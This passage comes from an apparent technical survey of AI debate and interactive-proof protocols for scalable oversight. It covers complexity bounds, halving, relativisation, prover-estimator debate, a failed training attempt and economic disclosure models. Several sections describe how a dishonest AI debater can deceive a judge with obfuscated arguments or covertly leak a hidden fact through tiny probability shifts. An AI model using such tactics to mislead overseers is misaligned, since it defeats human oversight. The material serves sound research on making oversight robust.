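With 200 variables, there are about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ combinations of values, but the debate has only 200 moves and the judge evaluates only one combination. Alice can win whatever Bob does if the formula is true, and Bob can win whatever Alice does if it is false. So if both play as well as possible, the winner shows whether the formula is true. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to a novice who cannot tell a good Go move from a bad one but can count the score after two experts finish a game.

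Longer debates settle harder questions. In the table below, which follows their analysis, q is the question and H is the judge's polynomial-time test.

| Moves | Alice wins if | Class | Analogous training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H accepts q | P | Supervised learning |
| One, by Alice | H accepts q with some x | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| Two, by Alice and then Bob | Some x makes H accept for every y | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
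| Polynomially many | Alice can answer every move by Bob | PSPACE | Longer games |

Debate with this kind of judge cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because an algorithm could work through all possible debates one at a time with only enough memory for the current one.

Irving and colleagues describe these results only as analogies and do not expect trainable models to solve every problem in PSPACE. Still, the theorem suggests that a judge's limited computing power need not restrict what the judge can supervise, though it does not show how well models can play the game.

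### Narrowing a dispute by halving

Debaters can also settle a dispute over a long calculation. Suppose Alice, Bob and the judge all have the ferry contract, which gives the opening balance of a penalty account and a rule for updating the balance each day. The question is what the balance will be after 1,024 days. The judge has time to apply the rule once but not 1,024 times.

Alice states a final balance, and Bob says it is wrong. In each round, Alice gives the balance at the midpoint of the disputed period, and Bob chooses the half he says contains the error. In this example, Alice falsified the update for day 700, then applied the rule correctly on every later day, starting from the wrong balance.

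| Round | Midpoint (day) | Is Alice's balance right? | Half that Bob chooses (days) | Updates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Yes | 512 to 1,024 | 512 |
| 2 | 768 | No | 512 to 768 | 256 |
| 3 | 640 | Yes | 640 to 768 | 128 |
| 4 | 704 | No | 640 to 704 | 64 |
| 5 | 672 | Yes | 672 to 704 | 32 |
| 6 | 688 | Yes | 688 to 704 | 16 |
| 7 | 696 | Yes | 696 to 704 | 8 |
| 8 | 700 | No | 696 to 700 | 4 |
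| 9 | 698 | Yes | 698 to 700 | 2 |
| 10 | 699 | Yes | 699 to 700 | 1 |

The judge applies the rule to the day 699 balance, gets a different balance from the one Alice gave for day 700, and decides in Bob's favor.

Bob can always do this if Alice's final balance is wrong. He chooses the second half if her midpoint balance is correct and the first half if it is wrong, so each period he chooses starts with a correct balance and ends with a wrong one. If Alice has told the truth, every update is correct, so she passes the judge's check whichever halves Bob chooses.

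Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one round, so 2ⁿ updates take n rounds, and about a million take 20. Debate can therefore handle exponentially long calculations, as long as the state after each step is short enough to write down. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the primes below 2ⁿ, and their judge only has to do some addition and test one number for primality. They note that simulating a process this way works only if the process is deterministic.

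The protocol depends on Bob choosing the halves, because a judge that picked them at random would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the single false update.

### Why the guarantee should survive an oracle

Many tasks depend on human judgement. For example, if the ferry contract excused "reasonable" delays, the daily update might include asking a person whether a delay was reasonable. Theorists represent that person as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions but nobody can inspect or rewrite. A result *relativises* if it still holds when all parties can consult the same oracle, whatever the oracle is.

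The theorem IP = PSPACE does not relativise. For almost every randomly chosen oracle, some questions can be settled with polynomial memory and the oracle, but a single prover cannot prove the answers to a polynomial-time verifier. The theorem's proof requires the verifier to evaluate the formula at numbers such as 5, not only at 0 and 1. A person can say whether a real delay was reasonable, which amounts to answering 0 or 1, but no delay has a description with a 5 where a 0 or 1 should be. Even if an oracle answered such questions, its answers would be unlikely to fit together as a polynomial.

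The debate theorem does relativise. Once Alice and Bob have chosen their values, the judge consults the oracle wherever the formula calls for it, and the game is otherwise unchanged. In the halving example, the judge might have to ask a person about the delay on day 700, but not about the other 1,023 days.

In June 2025, Irving proposed that an interactive proof must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. He presented this as a heuristic, partly because he had not defined exactly what counts as a non-relativising result. It applies when the verifier is something like a person, but if a program can do all the checking, algebraic proofs can still be used. Relativising is also not enough to make a proof relevant, because an oracle shared by everyone models the limits of human intuition but not the limits of the machine's own intuition.

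Irving finds the same pattern in NEXP, a larger class that includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long. Two provers who cannot communicate can prove any NEXP answer to a polynomial-time verifier, even if they cooperate, but that proof also uses algebra that fails with an oracle. The result holds with an oracle if the provers compete and the verifier can question each one repeatedly without letting it see its earlier answers, which forces it to answer consistently.

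### Single-prover protocols that allow an oracle

In *How to Avoid Debate*, published in July 2026, Chen, Kalai and Xi test the heuristic. They accept that proofs should relativise but doubt some of debate's requirements, such as two equally able models, one of them truthful. They look for protocols with an oracle and only one prover.

Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such protocol works for every computation. Suppose a computation takes a million yes-or-no human answers and outputs whether the number of yeses is odd. One false answer changes the output, and a verifier who checks 1,000 answers at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict either the computation or the oracle.

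Their restriction on the computation is *robustness*. A computation is ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the output. The simpler of their two methods for this case has three steps:

1. The prover runs the computation and sends a short cryptographic commitment to the full list of questions and answers, so that it cannot change them later.
2. The prover gives a short cryptographic argument that the computation produces the claimed output when it uses the answers on that list.
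3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them and puts the same questions to the oracle. It rejects the claim if any answer differs.

If the claim is false, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be wrong, because otherwise the computation's robustness would have made the output correct. When ε is 1%, the verifier checks 200 answers, whether the computation used ten thousand or ten million. The chance that none of the 200 checks finds a wrong answer is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, and repeating the protocol reduces it.

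The other restriction is that the oracle must behave like a low-degree polynomial. The verifier then needs to query it only once, at a random point.

The table gives approximate resource requirements, leaving out logarithmic factors, the length of each oracle query and the overhead of the cryptography. Here n is the length of the input, ℓ is the number of oracle queries in the computation, D is the computation's depth (its longest chain of dependent steps), and d is the number of stages in which queries depend on earlier answers. The first protocol accepts a false claim with probability at most 2^(−σ), where the verifier chooses σ.

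| Restriction | Sound against | Verifier's oracle queries | Rounds | Verifier's running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust computation | Any prover | σd/ε | dD | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Robust computation | Polynomial-time provers | 2/ε | Constant | 1/ε + n |
| Low-degree oracle | Polynomial-time provers | 1 | log n | n |

In all three protocols, the honest prover needs only polynomial time. One protocol protects against a prover with unlimited computing power, but its verifier's running time grows with the total number of oracle queries. The other two need less verifier time but rely on the cryptography being hard to break.

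These results are compatible with Irving's heuristic, but they weaken the conclusion that overseers need two provers. The low-degree version is hard to apply to people, because human judgment is not known to behave like a low-degree polynomial. Chen and colleagues suggest using it for databases such as the web, because any database has a low-degree extension, a polynomial that agrees with all its entries. But the polynomial's value at a random new point generally depends on every entry, so someone the verifier trusts must be able to compute it.

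Robustness is the more plausible assumption for human judgement. Chen and colleagues argue that people make mistakes, so an output that depends on a single answer isn't very meaningful. They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

The opening example from Chen and colleagues shows the limits of this protocol. The task is to check that every passage of a long legal contract is correct, and one bad passage makes that claim false. If five people judge each of 10,000 passages, changing three of the 50,000 answers can change the result, so the computation is robust only for ε below 0.006%, and 2/ε exceeds 33,000 queries. The protocol suits questions about whether nearly all passages are correct. Debate has a clear advantage when there is a single bad clause, because an opponent can point to it. Chen and colleagues leave open which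 realistic oversight tasks are robust.

### How much of the debate the judge must read

A polynomial-time judge could still need to read a very long debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure how much the judge must read by *debate query complexity*, the smallest number of bits of the input and the debate that a judge must inspect to reach the correct verdict. The debate itself can be any length.

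The first result concerns questions that a circuit can answer. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which performs a simple logical operation on two bits. If the circuit has s gates, the judge needs to inspect at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. Alice, who argues that the output is 0, writes down the value of every gate. Bob then names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs, or names the output gate if Alice's value for it is 1. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂(s) bits, and then the gate's value and its two inputs, which take three more. For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, slightly more than a million, the judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits.

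The method is correct for the same reason as halving. If the true output is 1 and Alice writes 0, at least one gate must be wrong, because a list with no wrong gates would end in 1. If the true output is 0 and Alice is honest, Bob has no error to name.

Bob's choices in the halving example, written as 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, form the binary number 1010111011, or 699, which is the number of correct updates before the false one. In the circuit protocol, Bob gives the whole number at once because Alice has already written everything down. This takes fewer rounds but requires a much longer transcript, and is impractical for a calculation with 2ⁿ steps.

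To cover PSPACE, Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the method to the judge's own work. Alice and Bob first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out the calculation a polynomial-time judge would use to reach a verdict, and Bob names a faulty gate in it. Because that calculation has a circuit of polynomial size, the real judge needs only O(log n) bits (at most a constant multiple of log n).

Conversely, every question that a judge can settle with O(log n) bits is in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with a polynomial-length "advice" string that may depend on the input's length but not its content.

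The figure of about 20 queries that Brown-Cohen and colleagues give for a million-bit input, regardless of the problem's complexity, is better understood as a minimum. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each in light of the previous ones, can reach at most 2ᵏ − 1 different positions, so any question that depends on all million input bits needs at least 20 queries. The upper bound still depends on the size of the circuit, but with n² = 10¹² gates it is still only 43 bits. Allowing the judge to choose positions at random and err up to a third of the time would lower the minimum by at most 3 bits.

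The number of bits is only a rough guide to human effort, because the judge also has to know how the circuit is wired, which is easy for a program to look up but hard for a person to remember. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the total would change if some steps required human value judgements.

### What the guarantees assume

In all these protocols, the verifier must do the final check correctly. Zhang and colleagues observe that formal analyses of debate and single-prover protocols treat human judgements as the definition of a correct answer. In their own model, a person can make mistakes when checking, and each additional check is another chance for a true claim to be wrongly rejected.

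Human error does more damage when a protocol makes more checks. Suppose a person's answer differs from the one on the prover's list 1% of the time by mistake. The robust protocol with ε = 1% makes 200 checks and rejects the claim if any fails, so an honest prover would succeed only about 13% of the time. In the halving debate, the judge makes one check, so the same error rate would make about 1% of verdicts wrong.

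Debate also requires both sides to find their best moves. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) limits the honest debater's running time, but a dishonest debater may still use an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw nobody can find efficiently.

The verifier and the provers must also have access to the same inputs and oracle. If the judge in the halving example had no copy of the contract, Bob could still narrow the dispute to day 700, but if he and Alice quoted different updating rules, the judge could not tell which was genuine, as with the coin in the sealed box. When an input is too large for the judge to read, Irving and colleagues let the debaters show small parts of it, but this works only if the debaters cannot fake those parts.

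## When the honest prover lacks computing power as well

In the halving debate over the penalty account, Bob wins because he knows the correct balance at every midpoint. With 1,024 updates, he can compute all of these balances. With 2¹⁰⁰ updates, the judge's task is still easy because 100 rounds narrow the dispute to a single update, but Bob could not work out which half contains the error on any computer. Irving and colleagues' theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

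If the debaters have realistic limits on computing power, a second computational asymmetry can arise between them. Finding a false step in a long argument can take an honest debater far more computation than it took the dishonest debater to insert it. Even if both debaters are copies of the same model, the honest one can lose because its task is harder.

### How the problem appeared in physics debates

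In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with people in every role. The debaters argued over physics problems involving icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string, before judges who knew too little physics to answer alone. Many of the first judges, hired online, were inattentive or reasoned poorly. The team then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

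Dishonest debaters could dodge questions, or make a vague claim and later choose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent dodging, the team made each debater state explicit claims, and each new round dealt with one disputed claim. To prevent vagueness, they used *cross-examination*, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent saved when the opponent made a statement. The copy does not know what was said later, so a liar has to settle the details in advance or risk a contradiction. Nobody can copy a person, so in these experiments a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement could answer instead.

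The new rules did not prevent one dishonest strategy. A dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if its answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It asserts the subclaim, asserts that the subclaim implies the answer, and then defends each assertion in the same way. Many repetitions produce an *obfuscated argument*, a large tree of plausible claims that contains an error somewhere, though neither debater knows where.

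Barnes and Christiano believed that they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied, and they found no easy way to locate the flaw except by looking at every claim. They gave worked examples as evidence but no measured success rate. When a commenter asked whether other experts could find the flaws, the reply was that the team had not tested this systematically.

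### A false argument whose steps are almost all true

Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how an error can spread out in this way. Suppose Alice must defend a false claim F. She picks a claim A that has an even chance of being true and that nobody can settle quickly, and asserts "A" and "if A, then F". An "if" statement in logic is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If A is false, Alice's first assertion is false and her second is true. If A is true, her first assertion is true and her second is false, because F is false. Either way, exactly one assertion is false, but nobody can tell which without settling A.

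Alice then splits each assertion in two, using further unsettled claims B and C:

| Step | Assertion | False when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If B, then A | A is false and B is true |
| 2 | If step 1 holds, then A | A is false and B is false |
| 3 | If C, then (if A, then F) | A is true and C is true |
| 4 | If step 3 holds, then (if A, then F) | A is true and C is false |

The four steps together imply F. Exactly one of them is false, so each has a 75% chance of being true. Ten rounds of splitting give 1,024 steps, each with a 99.9% chance of being true.

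Bob may know that F is false, perhaps from a shortcut unrelated to Alice's steps. His only honest reply is that one of the 1,024 steps is wrong and he cannot say which. But if Alice were defending a true claim with 1,024 correct steps, a dishonest Bob could say the same thing. A judge who checks 20 random steps has about a 2% chance of finding the error in the false argument. If the judge started with even odds and found no error, it should be only 50.5% confident that Alice's argument is sound.

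Barnes and Christiano looked for features that might distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Obfuscated arguments are long, and a single error can invalidate them, but the same was true of the honest arguments in their debates. Two honest trees already had around 30 claims each when less than half of the tree was written out. The debaters' confidence in the final claims of those trees never differed by more than about 100% versus 96%, so a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side.

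The honest debater could still win by convincing the judge that its opponent would have found any error that existed. This might work in a debate about whether a large number is prime. A standard test can show that the number is composite without finding its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can claim that it has no factor below some value X and none above X. An honest debater who reliably knew which claim to attack could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that errors in a proof about the test are much easier to find than the number's factors.

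Their physics arguments had no such visible difference. A commenter proposed holding a debate about whether an argument has this suspicious form. The reply was that an expert may be suspicious because solving many problems has given them a feeling that one approach is messier than another, and they may be unable to justify that feeling to a layperson.

Another commenter suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments first, so that the honest one can quote any unsupported sentence. This works only for arguments short enough to write out, so debate then covers only MA instead of PSPACE. MA is the class of problems whose yes answers have short proofs that a polynomial-time verifier can check using random choices.

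### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* keeps this restriction and minimises the judge's work. The debaters carry out a plan written in ordinary language, in which some steps consult an oracle for human judgement. At those steps, the debaters predict what a person would answer, and only the judge asks a real person. Training therefore needs only as many human answers as the judge requests. After training, nobody asks a person, and the user trusts Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw.

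If each judgement has a fixed yes-or-no answer, the protocol works like the circuit debate, in which the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes. Alice's written steps include the human answers she predicts. If the disputed step involves a judgement, the judge asks a person.

For a plan with T steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions a human must answer stays constant however long the plan is. Obfuscation fails because a person could judge any step Alice writes, and Bob can predict those judgements. He can therefore check the whole argument in about the time an honest Alice needs to write it.

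In this setting, cross-examination means that the judge may read only selected parts of the transcript, and anyone may question copies of the debaters that cannot communicate with each other. Making such a copy of a language model only requires deleting the earlier messages from its context. Without cross-examination, the debaters can use halving, but the judge's time grows with the memory the plan needs.

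People often disagree, so a second version of the protocol treats each judgement as a probability. In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and the plan excludes studies with clear methodological flaws. Suppose Alice predicts that 75% of raters would find such a flaw in a particular study. If Bob disputes this, the judge polls raters, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to 75%. If Bob doesn't dispute it, the protocol draws the answer at random, with a 75% chance that the study counts as flawed, and continues. Both debaters contribute to the random number, and cross-examination prevents either from choosing its contribution in response to the other's.

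This version has an extra condition, because tiny errors in thousands of steps could add up and change the conclusion. For some constant K, shifting the oracle's probabilities by at most δ must change the probability of a final yes by less than K times δ. The judge then accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 if Alice is honest, and a false one with probability at most 2/5 if Bob is honest. Repeating the debate widens the gap. The number of human answers grows with K² but not with T, but even when K is 1, the protocol's formula gives about 20 million answers to the disputed question, which is too many to be practical.

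The guarantee also assumes that debaters predict human judgements very accurately. The paper leaves open whether debate would still work if people answered some questions wrongly.

### What a tolerant judge lets through

A judge who polls a sample of people has to tolerate small differences between the result and Alice's prediction. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows how a debater can use that tolerance. Suppose Alice knows a fact that is irrelevant to the question, and shifts all her reported probabilities slightly up if it is true and slightly down if it is false. If each shift is less than 1/(16d), where d = 150K, an honest Bob will almost never have grounds to object, and Alice's chance of winning barely changes.

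The transcript still reveals the hidden fact. The information it carries grows at least in proportion to T times the square of the shift, until little uncertainty remains. With K equal to 1, the largest safe shift is about 1/2,400, so a substantial leak would take several million steps. The paper's more concrete example is a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater could correctly argue that it is, but choose evidence that hints that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge would reach the right verdict but might also come to believe that neglect was the cause, which nobody had debated.

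As a partial remedy, the paper lets Bob challenge Alice's average error over the last W rounds as well as a single report. Random errors tend to cancel out over many rounds, so a steady shift shows up in the average. With W set to 256, an honest Bob would catch a shift of 1/(16d), and Alice's chance of winning would fall below 1%. The check gives the judge more work and limits only this kind of leak. It also doesn't help when human judgement is wrong, because it treats human answers as correct.

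### Machine intuition as a second oracle

Doubly-efficient debate requires an argument whose every step a person could judge. A model that has learned good shortcuts may reach the answer in far fewer steps, none of which a person could judge directly. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up by the same team, represents these shortcuts by a second oracle, which the debaters can consult but the judge cannot. This oracle answers "yes", "no" or "don't know", and can answer everything the human oracle can and more. Each of its answers can be explained in steps that a person could judge, but the explanation may be long.

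Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 intuitive steps, and each step expands into 1,000 steps that a person could judge. The full human-readable argument has a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes the intuitive steps, Bob names a false one, Alice expands it, and Bob names a false step in the expansion for the judge to check. The debate seems to need only 2,000 steps.

The reduction disappears if Alice builds her argument from questions to which the second oracle answers "don't know". She can assert an answer to each question and make only one answer false. Bob has the same intuition as Alice, so he cannot tell which answer to attack without expanding all 1,000 steps, which brings the total back to a million.

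The post suggests that Bob could expose this bluff with a problem whose answer he secretly knows. In the factoring example, he would multiply two primes he has chosen and ask a fresh copy of Alice which ranges contain the factors. If the copy gave a confident wrong answer, the judge would know that Alice cannot answer such questions.

Bob's problem has to look like the ones in the debate, but nobody knows how to produce solved examples of some kinds of problem. One such problem is finding an input that a cryptographic scrambling function turns into a prescribed type of output. A commenter also pointed out that the fresh copy could say "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against Alice only if the two problems were known to be equally hard, a condition the team could not yet formalise.

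### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require Bob to find the flaw. He estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong. Their protocol, which first appeared in 2025, works as follows:

1. Alice answers the original question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
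2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out whether it would make the current claim true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob's payoff is the opposite of hers.
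5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. At the last level, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

Suppose Alice's argument depends on all 100 of its subclaims being true, but exactly one is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He thus gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true and the whole argument a 0% chance. Alice picks a subclaim for a person to judge and says that 99% is too low. She gains 0.01 if the subclaim is true, which has a 99% chance, and loses 0.99 if it is false, so her average gain is zero.

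The same numbers show the protocol's weakness. If all 100 subclaims are true, a dishonest Bob can give the same estimates. He is then completely wrong about the argument but only one percentage point wrong about each subclaim, so an honest Alice gains just 0.01 by exposing him.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore restrict the arguments that Alice can use. A split is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. For 100 subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 100. For a majority vote, ρ can be much smaller. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug are favourable, one-sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. This means Bob cannot deny the majority without being at least 25 percentage points wrong about some of the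 studies.

If Alice is honest, has a stable split at every level and can answer every subclaim, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is now the number of levels. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so that catching Bob late outweighs any earlier losses. If Alice is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that keeps her expected payoff below 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. This second guarantee does not need stability, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing by using fragile arguments, though the protocol may reject fragile arguments that are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might send mathematical proofs, where every step matters, to a proof-checking program and keep debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

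Under the theorem, Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice, but the amount he needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims, because he has to assign a probability to every combination of them. With ten subclaims the factor is above a billion, so a vote among 99 studies could not be handled in one split.

Other gaps remain between the theorem and a working system. The proof constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that uses the true answers, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find the strategy some other way. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice also holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's best strategy depends on hers. An earlier version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three of the paper's authors found and corrected the error.

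### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters to play this game, using QuALITY's multiple-choice questions about long texts. Two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge at the end of each debate. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to match these models' verdicts and used reinforcement learning to train the prover, with rewards based on those verdicts.

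Neither the estimator nor the prover improved reliably. In the main run, with the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had the text.

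Guan and Hou's experiment does not establish their conclusion that the failure is structural. They argue that incentives that work in theory need not produce behaviour that models can learn, but they also list small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts among the experiment's limitations. A prover that cannot write relevant subclaims is also not yet playing the game the theorem describes. Training failed before any model learned to obfuscate, so the results do not show whether the protocol would have protected the judge.

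### Random checks on stable arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the stability condition but removes the probability estimates. Alice splits her claim and says which subclaims are true. Bob can win at once by showing that the split's sensitivity to errors, ρ, is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues on it, until a person judges the last subclaim.

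Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the published papers on a question support her claim. If no majority does, she must be wrong about at least a quarter of the papers she called supportive, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of picking a false subclaim at random, even if he doesn't know which papers are flawed. If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single error would reverse the majority. Bob would have to check all 50, so Alice loses if the limit is 4.

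One debate with d levels has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of catching a false answer. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, that minimum is 1 in 1,024, and at that rate about 4,700 debates would catch a false answer 99% of the time. If each split had 99 subclaims, checking the whole tree would mean judging about 9.5 billion final claims.

Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol gives a guarantee for every individual question. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable. The protocol covers the same stable arguments as before. These overlap with the robust computations that a single prover can handle in *How to Avoid Debate*. That approach requires a description of the whole computation in advance, whereas here Alice can build her argument as the debate proceeds.

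Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the final questions are all different, the number of human answers needed to find a flaw is proportional to ρ^d. This count includes answers that Bob predicts, so the result does not contradict doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks a person only a few questions but Bob checks every step.

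The proof models human judgement as an oracle. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could use the oracle's internal workings, as the proof of IP = PSPACE does with a computation, because that would amount to reading the code behind a person's judgement. They see more hope in a weaker assumption about how people judge, or in a protocol that uses Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

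## What protocols can guarantee when the verifier lacks information

The debates and proofs described so far end with a step that the judge can check, such as one update to the penalty account. If the dispute is about a coin in a sealed box, the judge has nothing to check the last step against. Economists have studied this situation since the early 1980s, often using the example of a seller who knows a product's quality and a buyer who does not. Their results depend on whether the informed party can lie, and on whether it can stay silent without the other party inferring what it knows.

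### Why argument alone leaves the judge at 50%

Suppose Alice must argue that a coin that the judge cannot see shows heads, and Bob that it shows tails. Each can say anything and wants only to win. Their possible statements and rewards are the same whichever side is up, so if both play as well as possible, the judge decides for heads with the same probability, v, in either case. The judge is right with probability v when the coin shows heads and 1 − v when it shows tails, so with a fair coin the judge's accuracy is ½v + ½(1 − v) = 50%. Extra rounds and more capable debaters do not change this. Cross-examination does not change it either, because "heads" has no details for a liar to get wrong.

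Economists call statements that carry no direct penalty and that nobody can check *cheap talk*. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) showed that cheap talk can carry some information if the two parties want similar things. In their model, a sender knows the value of one number, and a receiver who understands the sender's motives takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither party could gain by changing its own strategy, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the number falls in. Under further assumptions, the receiver does better as the parties' preferences become more alike. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and corrected it without changing the theorem.

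For example, suppose that dredging a harbour will cost anything from 0 to 100,000 euros, with every amount equally likely, and only the ferry company knows the figure. The town wants to pay exactly the cost, while the company wants 10,000 more than the cost. If the town believed any figure it was given, the company would exaggerate. But the company can credibly say "low" when the cost is below 30,000 and "high" when it is above. The town then pays the midpoint of the range, which is 15,000 for "low" and 65,000 for "high". At a cost of exactly 30,000 the company would like 40,000, which is equally far from both payments. At lower costs it prefers the smaller payment, and at higher costs the larger one, so it has no reason to lie. If the company wanted at least 25,000 more than the cost, its messages would carry no information.

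A debater who wants to win regardless of the truth is like a company that always wants the largest payment. A second sender can help when the unknown has several dimensions. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) proves that the receiver can then almost always get two or more senders to reveal everything, however strongly their interests conflict with the receiver's. The receiver can ask each sender about the matters on which that sender has no reason to mislead. This doesn't work when two debaters compete over a single yes-or-no verdict, because there are no such matters for the judge to ask about.

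### Evidence that a prover can withhold but not fake

If Alice is allowed to open the box, the judge can work out which side the coin shows. She will open it whenever the coin shows heads, so if she leaves it closed, the judge can conclude that the coin shows tails. One prover is then enough, even if that prover always argues for heads.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives a similar example with a closed box of up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may be vague or silent, but cannot lie. A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. A seller who says nothing must have an empty box. Since buyers assume the worst that is consistent with what they hear, the seller does best to state the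 exact number.

This result assumes that buyers can check any statement after the sale at no cost, so lying is pointless, and that making the statement costs nothing. It also assumes that buyers know the seller knows the number, and that they reason correctly about why a seller would be vague. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested people's reasoning in a simple laboratory game. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information, at least without repeated feedback.

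Grossman also gives a case where disclosure is impractical. A doctor who wanted to explain in detail a contribution to the study of ulcers might first have to give the patient four years of medical training. Even if the doctor honestly disclosed every fact, the patient could still be unable to use the facts, because the patient would also lack computation in the sense used here.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, extends the argument to a salesman with many separate pieces of data. The salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase if the buyer can detect any withholding. This is a strong condition, because the buyer must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". In practice, a judge often cannot tell whether an AI system is hiding a fact or never had it.

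Milgrom then considers a buyer who can absorb only k facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable facts and the buyer assumes that every other fact is no better than the worst of those reported. The buyer understands how the salesman chose the facts but does not learn the details of the unreported ones. A judge with little time to read a 200-page ferry contract faces a similar difficulty. A consultant who argues that the company may cancel freely can show the judge clause 12, but would have to show the whole contract to prove that nothing else in it restricts that clause. A sceptical judge would therefore reject even an honest consultant's claim.

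With an opponent present, a party may not have to prove that it has left nothing out. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine whether competition between parties trying to influence a decision brings out all the relevant information, assuming that the information is verifiable. If the decision-maker reasons strategically, and knows which variables matter and what the parties want, competition may be unnecessary. If the decision-maker lacks that knowledge or strategic sophistication, competition is not generally enough, but it can reduce or eliminate the need for both when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

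Assigned debate has this opposition of interests. A fact that hurts Alice's case helps Bob's, so Bob will produce the schedule she leaves out. The judge has to understand the schedule, but does not need to have known it existed or wondered what Alice was hiding. This works only if Bob also has the contract and neither debater can forge a page. Some experimenters prevent forgery by marking verified quotations from a hidden text.

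Vaccari (2023) points out that such competition is reliable only if misreporting is prohibitively expensive, although people can often misreport at a reasonable cost. According to *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, when disclosing verifiable information is costly, each sender may disclose less because others disclose more, and adding a sender can leave the receiver worse off.

### A judge who can hear only part of the evidence

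Even an honest opponent cannot show the judge everything if time is short. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) looks for the best rules for a listener who can hear only two of five pieces of evidence.

Suppose five inspectors have each reported on whether an old ferry is fit for service. Each report supports either Alice, who argues yes, or Bob, who argues no, and the right answer is the one that most reports support. Alice and Bob have read all five reports, but each can show the judge only those that support their own side, and neither can forge a report. The five reports can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways, and Glazer and Rubinstein count how many of these lead the judge to the wrong answer.

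For comparison, a judge who ignored the debaters and read two reports chosen at random would be wrong in 10 of the 32 cases on average. If the two reports agreed, the majority would match them seven times in eight, and if they disagreed, the judge would have to guess.

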